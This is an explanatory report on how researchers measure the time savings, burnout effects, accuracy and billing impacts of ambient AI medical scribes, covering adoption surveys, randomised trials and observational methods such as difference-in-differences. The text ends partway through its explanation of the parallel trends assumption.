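# Measuring the real-world benefits and harms of deployed AI assistants: the case of ambient medical scribes

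## What ambient scribes do and why their effects are hard to measure

An ambient medical scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and uses a language model to draft the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. The note goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to read and write patient records. "Ambient" means that the recording runs in the background, so nobody has to dictate. Clinicians who wanted help with their notes used to dictate them, fill in templates or work with a human scribe, but most employers couldn't afford a human scribe for every clinician.

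Scribes are also a useful test case for measuring how a deployed AI assistant affects the people who use it and everyone else. Hospitals bought them quickly and in large numbers, and hospital software already logs much of what clinicians do on a computer. Researchers have since run randomised trials, compared clinics across many sites, audited notes for errors and analysed bills. Few other language model products in daily use have been studied as much, but the measured effect of scribes still depends a great deal on how researchers measure it.

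### From conversation to signed note

Clinicians should ask the patient's permission before using a scribe to record a visit, but practice varies. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners (GPs), 63% of those who used a scribe reported asking routinely, and they estimated that no more than a tenth of patients declined. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, warns in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that patients may not always know they are being recorded.

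The clinician starts an app, typically on a phone, and continues the consultation. A speech recognition model turns the audio into a transcript. Background noise or a badly placed microphone makes the transcript worse. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) reports that some products have trouble telling voices apart when several caregivers join the conversation.

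Next, a language model condenses the transcript into a structured note, with sections for the patient's history, the examination and, at the end, the plan. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes this step as extracting "key clinical details", which means the model leaves out most of the conversation. Evaluators call it an omission if the draft lacks something clinically relevant that came up in the consultation. A statement in the draft that nothing in the consultation supports is a fabrication, commonly called a hallucination.

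The recording also captures only what people say aloud. ASPE's *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), a background review by a US health department office for a federal advisory committee, points out that clinicians see and feel things during an examination that they never say aloud. Some now narrate the examination for the microphone, but they still have to type observations they would rather not voice in front of the patient.

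The clinician reviews, corrects and signs the draft, and is then responsible for its accuracy. The time a scribe saves is therefore the typing time it replaces minus the checking time it adds, and some clinicians avoid the tools because they expect checking to take longer than writing the note themselves. Colleagues then read the signed note in the EHR, and medical coders use it to assign the standard codes for the insurance claim. Many products now also suggest those codes, along with orders, referral letters and patient instructions, so two hospitals that both report using "a scribe" may have bought products with quite different functions.

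The EHR keeps the signed note and a record of clicks and keystrokes, from which analysts compute log data such as minutes spent writing notes. GAO notes that some tools do not store the audio and transcript. Without them, an outsider who wants to check the tool later has nothing to compare the note with.

### How many clinicians use scribes, and what buyers want from them

Published adoption figures range from 14% to 100%, largely because they count different things. The 100% figure comes from a survey of 43 health systems, led from Duke Health, in which every system reported some adoption activity, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by two Emory University researchers, counts hospitals instead. Of the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic, the largest EHR vendor,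 in June 2025, 1,744 (62.6%) belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. This method can count every hospital in a system when only a few sites have the scribe, and it excludes the 3,777 hospitals that don't use Epic.

Figures for individual clinicians are lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of physicians said they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category that includes more than scribes. That was up from 21% in 2024. In the UK, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 GPs were using a scribe in September and October 2025 and that another 23% had used one and stopped. The survey in *Ambient AI in primary care*, conducted only weeks earlier, found that 14% of 1,003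 GPs were current users. It is very unlikely that use nearly tripled in between. The two teams recruited GPs through different online services, and doctors who like AI scribes may well be more likely to volunteer for a survey about them.

Clinicians who have access to a scribe don't always use it. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that the university's health system made a scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025. By the end of March, 1,223 of them had used it, and 20.1% of visit notes involved it. The adoption rate was therefore about half if one counts clinicians, or about a fifth if one counts notes.

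Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, argue for the stricter count, the share of eligible visits. They report much heavier use at the Cleveland Clinic, where 4,826 of 6,130 eligible clinicians tried the tool. A year after the rollout, established users, defined as those with at least 50 uses, ran it in 70% of their eligible visits. The 70% excludes anyone who tried the scribe a few times and gave up, and several of the writers work for the vendor, Ambience Healthcare. Use has also exceeded expectations at Stanford Health Care, where Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way*, reported 48% adoption; executives had expected 30%.

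In 2024 and 2025, the Peterson Health Technology Institute convened a taskforce of health systems, scribe vendors and investors. The health systems wanted scribes mainly to reduce burnout, the exhaustion and detachment that come from work. Their next priorities were better care and doctors who look at the patient instead of the screen. They seldom cited financial gain from more visits or fuller documentation as the reason, though executives were keen to see some. One executive recalled that the doctors' happiness was "enough of a strategy early on". Even providers with the same motive measured different things. Of three that bought scribes to reduce burnout, one tracked after-hours work and note accuracy, another tracked time savings and uptake, and the third counted patients seen.

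### What a saved minute can turn into

If a scribe saves a doctor some typing, the doctor may finish fewer notes at home in the evening, work that American clinicians call "pajama time". This may ease burnout, which may in turn make the doctor less likely to quit. The clinic may instead use the saved time to book another patient. Members of the Peterson Health Technology Institute taskforce warned that even reporting on patient numbers could undo the relief and put clinicians off the tool. Hughes (2026), in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, reported that some physicians think they should earn more if AI makes them more efficient.

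The note also affects later care and billing. An accurate note helps the next clinician, but an error can mislead them about the patient's history or drugs. In the United States, a more detailed note can also support a higher bill for the same visit. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), patients who owe a percentage of the bill then pay more, insurers raise premiums because they expect more such bills, and some insurers cut payments across the board, which would also hurt small and rural practices that never bought a scribe. A higher bill may still be correct, though nobody can tell from the bill alone. ASPE raises the possibility that scribes capture illness that clinicians used to leave out of the note, and that this leads to earlier treatment and lower costs later.

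| Link in the chain | Who gains if it goes well | Who pays or carries the risk | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of typing | Clinician | Employer, through the licence fee | Hospital and EHR vendor (log data) |
| After-hours work | Clinician | Clinician, if new tasks fill the time | Hospital and EHR vendor (log data) |
| Burnout | Clinician; employer, if fewer people leave | Employer, which has to replace leavers | Clinicians themselves; whoever surveys them; personnel departments |
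| Number of visits | Employer; patients waiting for an appointment | Clinician, with a fuller day; insurers | Hospital schedules; insurers' claims |
| Note accuracy | Patient; the next clinician | Clinician who checks; patient, if an error slips through | Hospital (signed note); scribe vendor (draft and recording, where it keeps them) |
| Billing | Hospital or practice | Insurers; patients, through their share of the bill | Hospital billing office; insurers |
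| Patient care | Patient | Patient | Several providers' records; insurers' claims; patients |
| Total spending | Providers, if it rises; those who fund care, if it falls | Insurers, employers, patients, taxpayers | Insurers and public programmes such as Medicare |

No single party can observe all of a scribe's effects. A hospital that buys one can measure how long doctors spend on notes and how much they work in the evenings, but it can't follow patients who go elsewhere or see the effect on next year's premiums. Insurers receive bills from all providers, but the bills arrive months late and don't show how tired the doctor was. McDill (2026) describes a University of Minnesota study, due to finish in December 2026, that uses nationwide claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The study aims to work out how much of any change in spending comes from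 more visits and how much from more intensive coding, meaning more diagnoses or higher-paid services on the claim. Claims are the right data for that question, but they don't record time spent on notes, burnout or whether the note was accurate.

### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

For every outcome in the chain, the tool's effect is the outcome with it minus the outcome for the same clinicians and patients over the same period without it. For example, let *Y*₁ be the minutes a doctor spends on notes today with a scribe, and *Y*₀ the minutes the same doctor would have spent today without one. The effect is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. Researchers can observe only one of the two, so they have to estimate the other, called the counterfactual, from other doctors or from the same doctor at another time.

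Many of the effects are hard to measure because they are small for each person and spread over a great many people. The licence prices that ASPE collected run from about $150 to $600 or more per clinician per month, which is between 50 cents and $2 a visit for a doctor with 300 visits a month. If the average bill went up by $3, the increase would cover the licence and no patient would notice, but it would add $30 million over ten million visits. Saving one minute a visit is also hard to detect, because it is lost in the ordinary variation between quiet and busy days. Larger studies can detect small effects, but to detect an effect half as large with the same confidence, a study needs about four times as many clinicians.

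Other effects are self-reported because they can only be measured by asking users. Researchers can use log data to check a doctor's claim that the scribe saves an hour a day, but not a claim that the work feels lighter. Self-reports are still evidence, but they come from people who know they have the new tool and may hope to keep it. They also come only from those who reply. When Vanderbilt University surveyed clinicians about its scribe, 209 responded, or 22.1% of those asked.

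A comparison is confounded when adopters differ from non-adopters in ways that affect the outcome, or when something else changed at the same time as the tool arrived. For example, suppose doctors who adopt a scribe spend 80 minutes a day on notes with it and would have spent 90 without it, while colleagues who decline it spend 60. The scribe saves its users 10 minutes a day, but comparing them with non-users makes it look as if it adds 20. The observed gap (+20) is the sum of the effect on users (−10) and the gap that would have existed anyway (+30), and the raw data don't separate the two.

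Hospitals and clinicians that use scribes differ from those that don't. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, the Emory count, found that the median hospital with a scribe had 131,405 outpatient visits a year and a small operating surplus, while the median hospital without one had 82,221 visits and a small loss. A difference in billing between the two groups could come from the software or from whatever already made the first group busier and richer. Derksen and colleagues found that British GPs who train other GPs had about three times the odds of having used a scribe as those who don't. Other changes can also accompany the software. Merlino and colleagues report that the Cleveland Clinic gave clinicians access only after a training session and provided round-the-clock support, so a before-and-after comparison there would measure the combined effect of the software,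 training and support.

One partial remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone who was offered a scribe with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. This dilutes the effect. If half of the clinicians take up the offer, as at Vanderbilt, and each of them saves 10 minutes a day, the average saving across everyone offered a scribe is 5 minutes. That average is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy licences for its entire staff, and enthusiasts can no longer bias the result by choosing to use the tool. The method requires a comparable group without the offer. Vanderbilt had no such group inside its health system because it switched the scribe on everywhere on a single day.

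## Running a randomised trial

A hospital can create the comparison group that Vanderbilt lacked by randomly choosing which doctors get the scribe, or which get it first. Enthusiasts and sceptics are then equally likely to get it, so with enough doctors, the group without the scribe shows roughly how the other group would have fared without it. The groups will still differ a little by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large such differences tend to be.

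Teams at three American academic health systems have run such trials. The teams at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Wisconsin published their results on the same day in November 2025, and the Duke University team published its results in May 2026.

### Choosing a design

Randomising visits gives the most precise estimate of time per note. The app would switch on for a random half of each doctor's visits, so differences in writing speed between doctors wouldn't affect the comparison. But this design can't measure the app's effect on after-hours work or burnout, because each doctor's evening work and exhaustion would reflect visits both with and without it. Using the app can also change how doctors write notes without it, for example if they copy the layout of an AI draft into notes typed by hand. All three teams randomised clinicians instead, which also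 matches how hospitals buy licences.

The UCLA team ran a parallel-group trial, in which some physicians got a scribe and the others worked as usual until the trial ended. The Wisconsin team ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which every participant eventually got the tool, at a randomly assigned time. A hospital that has already paid for the licences is more likely to accept this design, but the control group shrinks with every step. The Duke team ran a crossover trial, in which every participant used two products in random order.

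Researchers also need to name a primary outcome in advance. If a tool has no effect and a team tests twenty independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the team has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. UCLA named the logged time clinicians spent in notes. Wisconsin named two well-being scores from a questionnaire its health system already used.

A trial needs to run long enough that it isn't just measuring people learning an app, but not so long that the control group is still denied the tool after the hospital's executives want to roll it out. UCLA chose two months and counted only the second month towards its primary outcome. Wisconsin dealt with some early problems before its trial, in an implementation phase when staff built the technical workflows. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes this phase.

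The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Afshar and Baumann, in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, explain that they planned the Wisconsin trial to have an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely clinicians' scores spread. They accepted a 2.5% risk of a false positive on each of their two outcomes. For two parallel groups that each answer one survey, the standard formula is

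*n* per group = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*² = 2(2.24 + 1.04)² / 0.44² ≈ 111,

where *z*₁ comes from the false-positive risk, *z*₂ from the chance of detection and *d* is the effect in standard deviations. That makes about 220 people. Wisconsin managed with 66 because it surveyed the same people repeatedly. The planners assumed a correlation of 0.65 between one clinician's scores at different times. If σ² is the variance of scores across clinicians, the difference between two people's scores has a variance of 2σ², but the difference between two scores from the same person has a variance of only 2σ²(1 − 0.65) = 0.7σ². Comparing people with themselves removes about two thirds of the noise.

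The budget sometimes determines how many clinicians a trial can enrol. The team at Duke enrolled as many as it had software licences for, according to *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26*, a column on a health technology site.

### The UCLA trial

The UCLA trial, which Lukac, Turner and colleagues report in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), ran from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. According to their preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, they recruited 313 outpatient physicians through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders, and 238 qualified. The team assigned these 238, who came from 14 specialties, in equal proportions to Microsoft's Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX) Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or usual care.

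With only about 79 physicians in each arm, simple randomisation could by chance have put most of the physicians who were slow at writing notes in one arm. The team therefore used covariate-constrained randomisation, in which a computer generates many possible allocations, discards those where the arms differ too much on chosen characteristics, and picks one of the rest at random. The characteristics were time in notes, burnout score and clinic days per week.

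The website Syfrah (2025) republishes the trial's registration, which defines the primary outcome. For each physician, the researchers took the average time per note in the second month and compared it with the average over the six months before enrolment, on a logarithmic scale:

change = ln(time per note in month two) − ln(time per note at baseline).

On this scale, a physician who goes from 10 minutes to 9 counts the same as one who goes from 3 minutes to 2.7, so a few very slow writers can't dominate the average. The team submitted the registration, which fixed the outcome, on 9 December, five weeks after the trial began but before the second month's data were complete.

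Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of 24,696 visits and Nabla in 29.5% of 23,653. Relative to the control group, time in notes fell by 9.5% in the Nabla arm, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 1.8% to 17.2%. In the DAX arm it fell by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% decrease to a 5.9% increase.

Without a control group, a trial can overstate how much time a scribe saves. According to UCLA Health's press release *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, average time per note in the Nabla arm fell 15%, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But physicians with no scribe also got faster, from 4:22 to 4:04. A hospital that gave everyone Nabla and compared times before and after would have attributed a saving of 41 seconds per note to the software, when the control group suggests about 23. For a doctor who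 writes 20 notes a day, that is just under eight minutes a day.

A significant result for Nabla and a non-significant one for DAX don't establish that Nabla works and DAX doesn't. The DAX data are consistent with no effect, but also with a saving of 9.4%, almost exactly the estimate for Nabla. Researchers have to test the difference between the products directly, and that difference has its own uncertainty. In the preprint's direct comparison, physicians with Nabla spent 7.8% less time in notes than those with DAX (interval 0.1% to 15.5%, *p* = 0.05). The abstract of the journal version leaves this comparison out. The evidence leans towards Nabla, but it would be a weak basis for choosing a supplier, because the interval reaches almost to zero and comparing three arms in pairs raises the probability that at least one difference looks significant by chance.

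The trial was also too small to detect modest savings reliably. Its confidence interval extends 7.7 percentage points either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 3.9 points. A trial with that precision has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true saving is about 11% or more.

The surveys favoured both products.

| Survey score, difference from control | DAX (95% interval) | Nabla (95% interval) |
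|---|---|---|
| Mini-Z 2.0: burnout, stress and work environment (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Physician task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

DAX users reported at least as much relief as Nabla users, even though the logs show no clear time saving for DAX users. Perhaps the relief comes from not having to type while a patient talks. It may also come partly from knowing they have the new tool, a bias that affects every survey outcome here. The preprint concluded that scribes "led to modest improvements" in burnout, but the journal version describes only potential improvements that larger trials need to confirm.

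Physicians also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and they reported one mild adverse event. The two scribe arms had about 15,000 scribed visits in total. If nobody reports a serious event in that many visits, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 5,000, or higher if some events went unnoticed.

### From 9.5% overall to 32% per scribed visit

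Physicians in the Nabla arm left the scribe off in seven visits out of ten, and the 9.5% is an average over all of them. To estimate the saving when they did use it, let *p* be the share of visits with the scribe, *e* the percentage saving in those visits and *u* the percentage saving in the rest. If notes would otherwise take equally long in both kinds of visit, then

average saving = *p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × *u*.

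If the whole effect comes from using the scribe, then *u* = 0 and *e* = 9.5 / 0.295, or about 32%. The effect of 23 seconds per note becomes 78 seconds per scribed note. The uncertainty grows by the same factor, so the interval runs from 6% to 58%. The same calculation for DAX gives 5%.

The 32% is less reliable than the 9.5%, because physicians chose which visits to record, and random assignment protects only the intention-to-treat comparison from selection bias. Setting *u* to zero assumes that the offer had no effect on unrecorded visits, which would be wrong if, say, the scribe training also taught physicians quicker ways to use the EHR. If that made their other notes 3% faster, the saving per scribed visit would drop to 25%. If switching between two ways of working instead made those notes take 3% longer, the saving would rise to 39%.

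Physicians may also reserve the scribe for long, complicated visits. If the 29.5% of visits that were scribed would normally account for 40% of all note-writing time, the saving in those visits is 9.5 / 0.40, or 24%. If physicians instead preferred it for quick, simple visits that normally make up 20% of writing time, the saving is 9.5 / 0.20, or nearly 48%.

The primary outcome covers the second month, while the count of visits appears to cover the whole trial. If use had climbed to 35% by the second month, the estimate would be 27%. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the control group used a scribe. If control physicians had used one for 5% of their visits, the difference in use would be 24.5 percentage points and the estimate would rise to 39%.

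Even if the 32% estimate is correct, it applies only to visits in which physicians chose to use the scribe. They presumably skipped many visits because they expected it to help less, so a hospital can't expect a 32% saving from making the scribe compulsory. The 9.5% estimate is safer for decisions about licences, provided that the hospital's clinicians would use the scribe about as often as UCLA's did.

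### The Wisconsin trial

The Wisconsin team enrolled 66 practitioners at UW Health, the university's health system: 48 physicians, 13 physician assistants and five nurse practitioners. They used a scribe made by Abridge. UW Health bought the licences, and the company did not fund the trial. The researchers drew lots separately within family medicine, internal medicine, paediatrics and a group of other specialties, so that each wave had a similar mix. The registration, which Syfrah (2024) republishes, sets out this schedule:

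| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (22 people) | Usual practice | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 2 (21 people) | Usual practice | Usual practice | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 3 (23 people) | Usual practice | Usual practice | Usual practice | Scribe |

Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), a summary of a talk by the trialists, gives the starting weeks as 1, 7 and 13 instead. Under that schedule, there would have been no period when everybody worked as usual.

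In a stepped-wedge trial, more people have the tool as time passes, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the tool. A winter flu season, for instance, could make everyone more tired just as the last wave starts. The analysis has to separate the two. In simplified form, the Wisconsin model is

score of clinician *i* in period *t* = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *δxᵢₜ* + noise.

Here *a*ᵢ is the clinician's own usual level, *b*ₜ is whatever affects everyone in that period, *x*ᵢₜ is 1 if the clinician has the scribe and 0 if not, and *δ* is the effect of the scribe. Under the registered schedule, all clinicians have the scribe by week 19, but in weeks 7 to 18 some have it while others are still waiting, which makes it possible to estimate *δ* separately from *b*ₜ.

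The model assumes that time affects all three waves alike and that the scribe helps as much in a clinician's first weeks as later on. The researchers checked whether the effect changed over time and found little sign that it did. However, the waves started with different average professional fulfilment scores: on a scale of 1 to 5, 3.66 in the first wave, 3.56 in the second and 3.08 in the third, which also had the highest burnout score. Groups of about 22 can differ this much by chance. The *a*ᵢ term removes such differences if they last, but not if the third wave's scores would soon have improved without the scribe.

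Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, gives the published paper's effect sizes. The exhaustion score, which also covers detachment from other people at work, fell by 0.44 points (interval 0.25 to 0.62, *p* < 0.001), and fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28, *p* = 0.04).

The *p*-value of 0.04 for fulfilment was not significant in this trial, because the team had split the usual 5% threshold between two primary outcomes and required each to reach 2.5%. The matching 97.5% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.30, which includes zero. This doesn't show that scribes leave fulfilment unchanged, and a larger trial might well confirm a small gain. At baseline the standard deviation of fulfilment scores was 0.75, so the 0.14-point difference is about 0.19 standard deviations, less than half of what the researchers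 had designed the trial to detect.

Whether 0.44 points is a large drop depends on the scale. Xi describes the exhaustion score as running from 10 to 50, where 0.44 would be trivial. Afshar and Baumann's slides give a range of 1 to 5 and a baseline average of 2.49, which makes the drop about 18%, close to the 20% reduction in burnout in the Grand Rounds summary. That percentage is partly arbitrary, because it depends on where the scale starts. The registration scores each question from 0 to 4, and on that scale the same answers would give a baseline of 1.49 and a reduction of 30%. The share of participants above the questionnaire's cut-off for high exhaustion is easier to picture. It fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, but unlike the model, this comparison doesn't adjust for changes over time.

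Time in notes, scaled to an eight-hour day, fell by 0.36 hours, or about 21 minutes (interval 0.17 to 0.55 hours). After-hours work fell by about 30 minutes, but this reduction depended on a small number of extreme values. Scaling to an eight-hour day can create such values. For example, a clinician who has one scheduled hour and spends two hours on records that evening appears in the data with 16 hours of after-hours work. When the researchers excluded the top 3% of observations as artefacts, the reduction in after-hours work shrank to 0.19 hours, or 11 minutes (interval 0 to 0.38 hours), and was no longer significant.

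Time in notes still fell by 0.34 hours when the top 0.5% of observations were excluded, and the interval narrowed to between 0.25 and 0.43 hours. But some of the long evenings excluded may have been real, and a scribe may help most with those. The after-hours saving is therefore probable, but its size is uncertain. UW Health nevertheless announced a cut in "documentation time" of 30 minutes a day in a press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. That matches the after-hours figure before the exclusions, while the figure for notes is 21 minutes. The two figures also can't be added together, because a note written in the evening counts towards both.

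### When everyone already has a scribe

Randomised trials of scribes are still rare. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 27 sources, included two. They may also become harder to run, because few doctors will volunteer for a control group if it means giving up a tool they like. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, a study of visit notes, warns that the rapid spread of scribes "may largely preclude" such trials.

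A hospital in that position can still randomise which product clinicians use. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, gave 160 outpatient clinicians at Duke two scribes in turn, with half starting on product A and half on B. Among the 136 whose surveys they analysed, satisfaction with workflow rose by 2.51 points on a seven-point scale with B and by 1.91 with A, a difference of 0.60 (interval 0.32 to 0.90). Clinicians also spent 3.19 fewer minutes a day in notes with B than with A (1.50 to 4.87). After-hours work did not differ meaningfully between the two.

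A difference of three minutes a day is small, but the trial could detect it because each clinician tried both products. The trial randomised only the order in which clinicians used them, so randomisation supports only the comparison of B with A. Burnout scores also fell with both tools, but nobody went without a scribe during the trial, so this is a before-and-after result and has the usual weaknesses of one. It should be treated with caution, because UCLA's control group sped up by 18 seconds a note with no new software.

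In a crossover trial, the first treatment can affect results for the second. Dr. Jayne describes phases of about a month, separated by ten days in which clinicians trained on the next product while still using the current one, so they had no scribe-free break in which old habits could fade. The team also offered extra training to clinicians who rarely used the scribe, or asked whether they wanted to withdraw. If more clinicians withdrew out of dislike for one product than for the other, the remaining answers would make that product look better than it was.

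Researchers can also use the random assignment from an earlier trial to answer a new question. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), a registry entry, describes a follow-up to the UCLA trial that uses surveys patients had already filled in about how well their doctor listened and explained. The intention-to-treat analysis compares patients of physicians assigned a scribe with patients of those assigned none. The entry lists no results yet, but the approach needs no new recruitment, and the patients were rating their doctors rather than software they hoped to keep.

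### What random assignment leaves unsolved

Clinicians will notice whether software is writing their notes. A drug trial can give the control group a dummy pill, but a dummy scribe would have to produce useless notes, which doctors would spot on the first day. UCLA's registration lists the participants as blinded because nobody told physicians which tool they had, but the later registry entry for the same trial more realistically lists it as open. The lack of blinding can affect even logged minutes, because a doctor who knows that someone is timing notes may hurry.

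Participants were also volunteers. Wisconsin required them to be willing to use the scribe, to complete training, to own an Apple device and to see at least 20 patients a week. Median use there was 71% of notes, more than double the rate at UCLA, where physicians needed only half a day of clinic a week to qualify. Random assignment makes the comparison among volunteers fair, but it provides no evidence about colleagues who never signed up. At Vanderbilt, which offered the scribe to everyone, only a fifth of visit notes involved it. There is some evidence from Wisconsin that heavy use can continue after a trial. Afshar and Baumann report that 556 clinicians there later used the scribe for 64.2% of applicable notes. UW Health had not yet reached its target of 800 users, so the 556 may not have included the most reluctant clinicians.

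None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether less exhausted doctors stay in their jobs. The study periods at UCLA and Duke also included holidays, when clinics run differently. Each trial took place within a single academic health system with its own note templates and support staff. Adding more doctors from the same system would narrow the confidence interval but would not show how a scribe performs in a small rural practice. A trial across several systems could show this if it randomised clinicians separately within each one.

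The product can also change during the trial. Afshar and Baumann note that the vendor controlled the software and updated it without notice, so they had no guarantee that a scribe would work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. In a parallel trial, an update reaches all users of the product at once, so the result is an average over versions. In a stepped-wedge trial, the last wave may never use the version that the first wave started on, and an improvement in the software can look like a benefit of longer experience. The Wisconsin team monitored its usage data for sudden shifts during the trial. Products can also change before the results are published, since publication takes longer than most updates. UCLA's physicians stopped contributing data in January 2025, and the paper appeared that November. The registration describes Nabla as using language models "like Azure OpenAI's GPT-4", a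 model from 2023. A hospital choosing a scribe at the end of 2026 will be buying a product built on much stronger models. The 9.5% may be too low for that product, but finding out would require a new trial.

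## Estimating effects when clinicians choose whether to adopt

Hospitals that have already rolled out a scribe can't randomise who gets it, but their EHR logs usually go back years and cover both the clinicians who adopted it and those who didn't. The weakest way to use those logs is to compare adopters before and after they got the scribe. Comparing adopters with non-adopters, matched or weighted to resemble them, is better. Difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, is usually best. Evaluators should combine it with an event study, which estimates the gap between the two groups in each month before and after adoption.

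| Design | What has to be true | How to check | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Without the scribe, nothing would have changed | Look at non-adopters over the same months | Their figures change too |
| Matched or weighted controls | Clinicians who look alike on the measured characteristics would have had the same results without the scribe | Compare the groups after weighting; test an outcome the scribe shouldn't affect | The groups still differ, or the scribe seems to change the unrelated outcome |
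| Difference-in-differences with an event study | Without the scribe, both groups would have changed by the same amount | Plot the gap between them in the months before adoption | The gap was already growing or shrinking, or it jumps just before adoption |

### Comparing adopters with their own past

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) reports that note work fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour among 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who chose to adopt a scribe, a drop of 39 minutes over eight scheduled hours. The physicians joined between early December and early February, so the 12-week baseline fell mostly in autumn and the winter holidays, and the follow-up ran into spring. Some of the drop may therefore be seasonal.

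The result can also depend on how long after adoption it is measured. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a Massachusetts programme in which AI drafted notes and a remote human scribe finished them. After-hours work was 32% above baseline on day 10 and 42% below it on day 50. Learning the system may explain the reversal, but the volunteers also differed from their colleagues. Only 66 of 181 eligible clinicians signed up, and they had more patients on their lists (691 against 544).

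### Weighting the non-adopters

In July 2024, the University of Chicago offered all its outpatient physicians and advanced practice clinicians (such as nurse practitioners) a three-month pilot of Abridge's scribe. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 clinicians who used it with 478 who didn't. Physicians made up 94% of the users and 77% of the non-users. The users also scored higher on Epic's measure of how well clinicians use its software (4.8 against 3.7).

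To make the groups comparable, the team estimated each clinician's propensity score *e*, the probability of being a user given characteristics such as sex, specialty, years in practice and past time in notes. Each user got a weight of 1 − *e* and each non-user a weight of *e*. A user with a score of 0.9 counts for only 0.1, because few non-users resemble that person, while a non-user with the same score counts for 0.9. After weighting, the groups had nearly the same average on every characteristic in the model. The result mainly describes clinicians whose characteristics made them about as likely to be users as non-users.

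In the weighted comparison, users spent 15.9% less time in notes per appointment (interval 10.4% to 21.2%), or 1.8 minutes, and 8.5% less time in the EHR overall (3.9% to 12.8%), or 2.4 minutes. After-hours documentation and the number of appointments did not differ significantly. Users recorded 48.3% of their visits. If the whole effect came from those visits, they saved about 33% of note time in each, close to the 32% calculated for Nabla at UCLA. Heavier use may explain why the average saving was larger in Chicago, but the UCLA figure is very uncertain, so the match could be due to chance.

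The time clinicians took to close a visit's record shows why the comparison group matters. The users' median fell from 24.4 hours before the pilot to 17.3 during it, while the non-users' median rose from 16.9 to 17.7. The users had only caught up with their colleagues, and some might have done so without a scribe. In the weighted comparison, the difference was no longer significant.

Weighting can only balance characteristics that were measured. Pearlman and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be keener on new technology in ways their data don't capture. They also excluded clinicians who enrolled but never used the scribe. This probably makes 15.9% an overestimate of the effect of offering a scribe, because those clinicians would have saved little or nothing.

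### Subtracting the change that everyone shares

Weighting compares levels of an outcome, whereas difference-in-differences compares changes, a distinction that *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) sets out in detail. The formula, using group averages, is

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before).

In the earlier example, adopters would spend 90 minutes a day on notes without a scribe, the scribe saves them 10, and their non-adopting colleagues spend 60. Suppose a new rule adds 5 minutes of documentation for everyone in the month the scribe arrives. Adopters go from 90 to 85 minutes and non-adopters from 60 to 65. A before-and-after study of adopters finds a saving of only 5 minutes. Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change, which gives the correct effect, (85 − 90) − (65 − 60) = −10. The permanent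 30-minute gap between the groups cancels out, even if nobody knows what caused it.

The method relies on the parallel trends assumption. If *Y*₀ is again the time a clinician would spend without a scribe, the assumption is

average change in *Y*₀ among adopters = average change in *Y*₀ among non-adopters.

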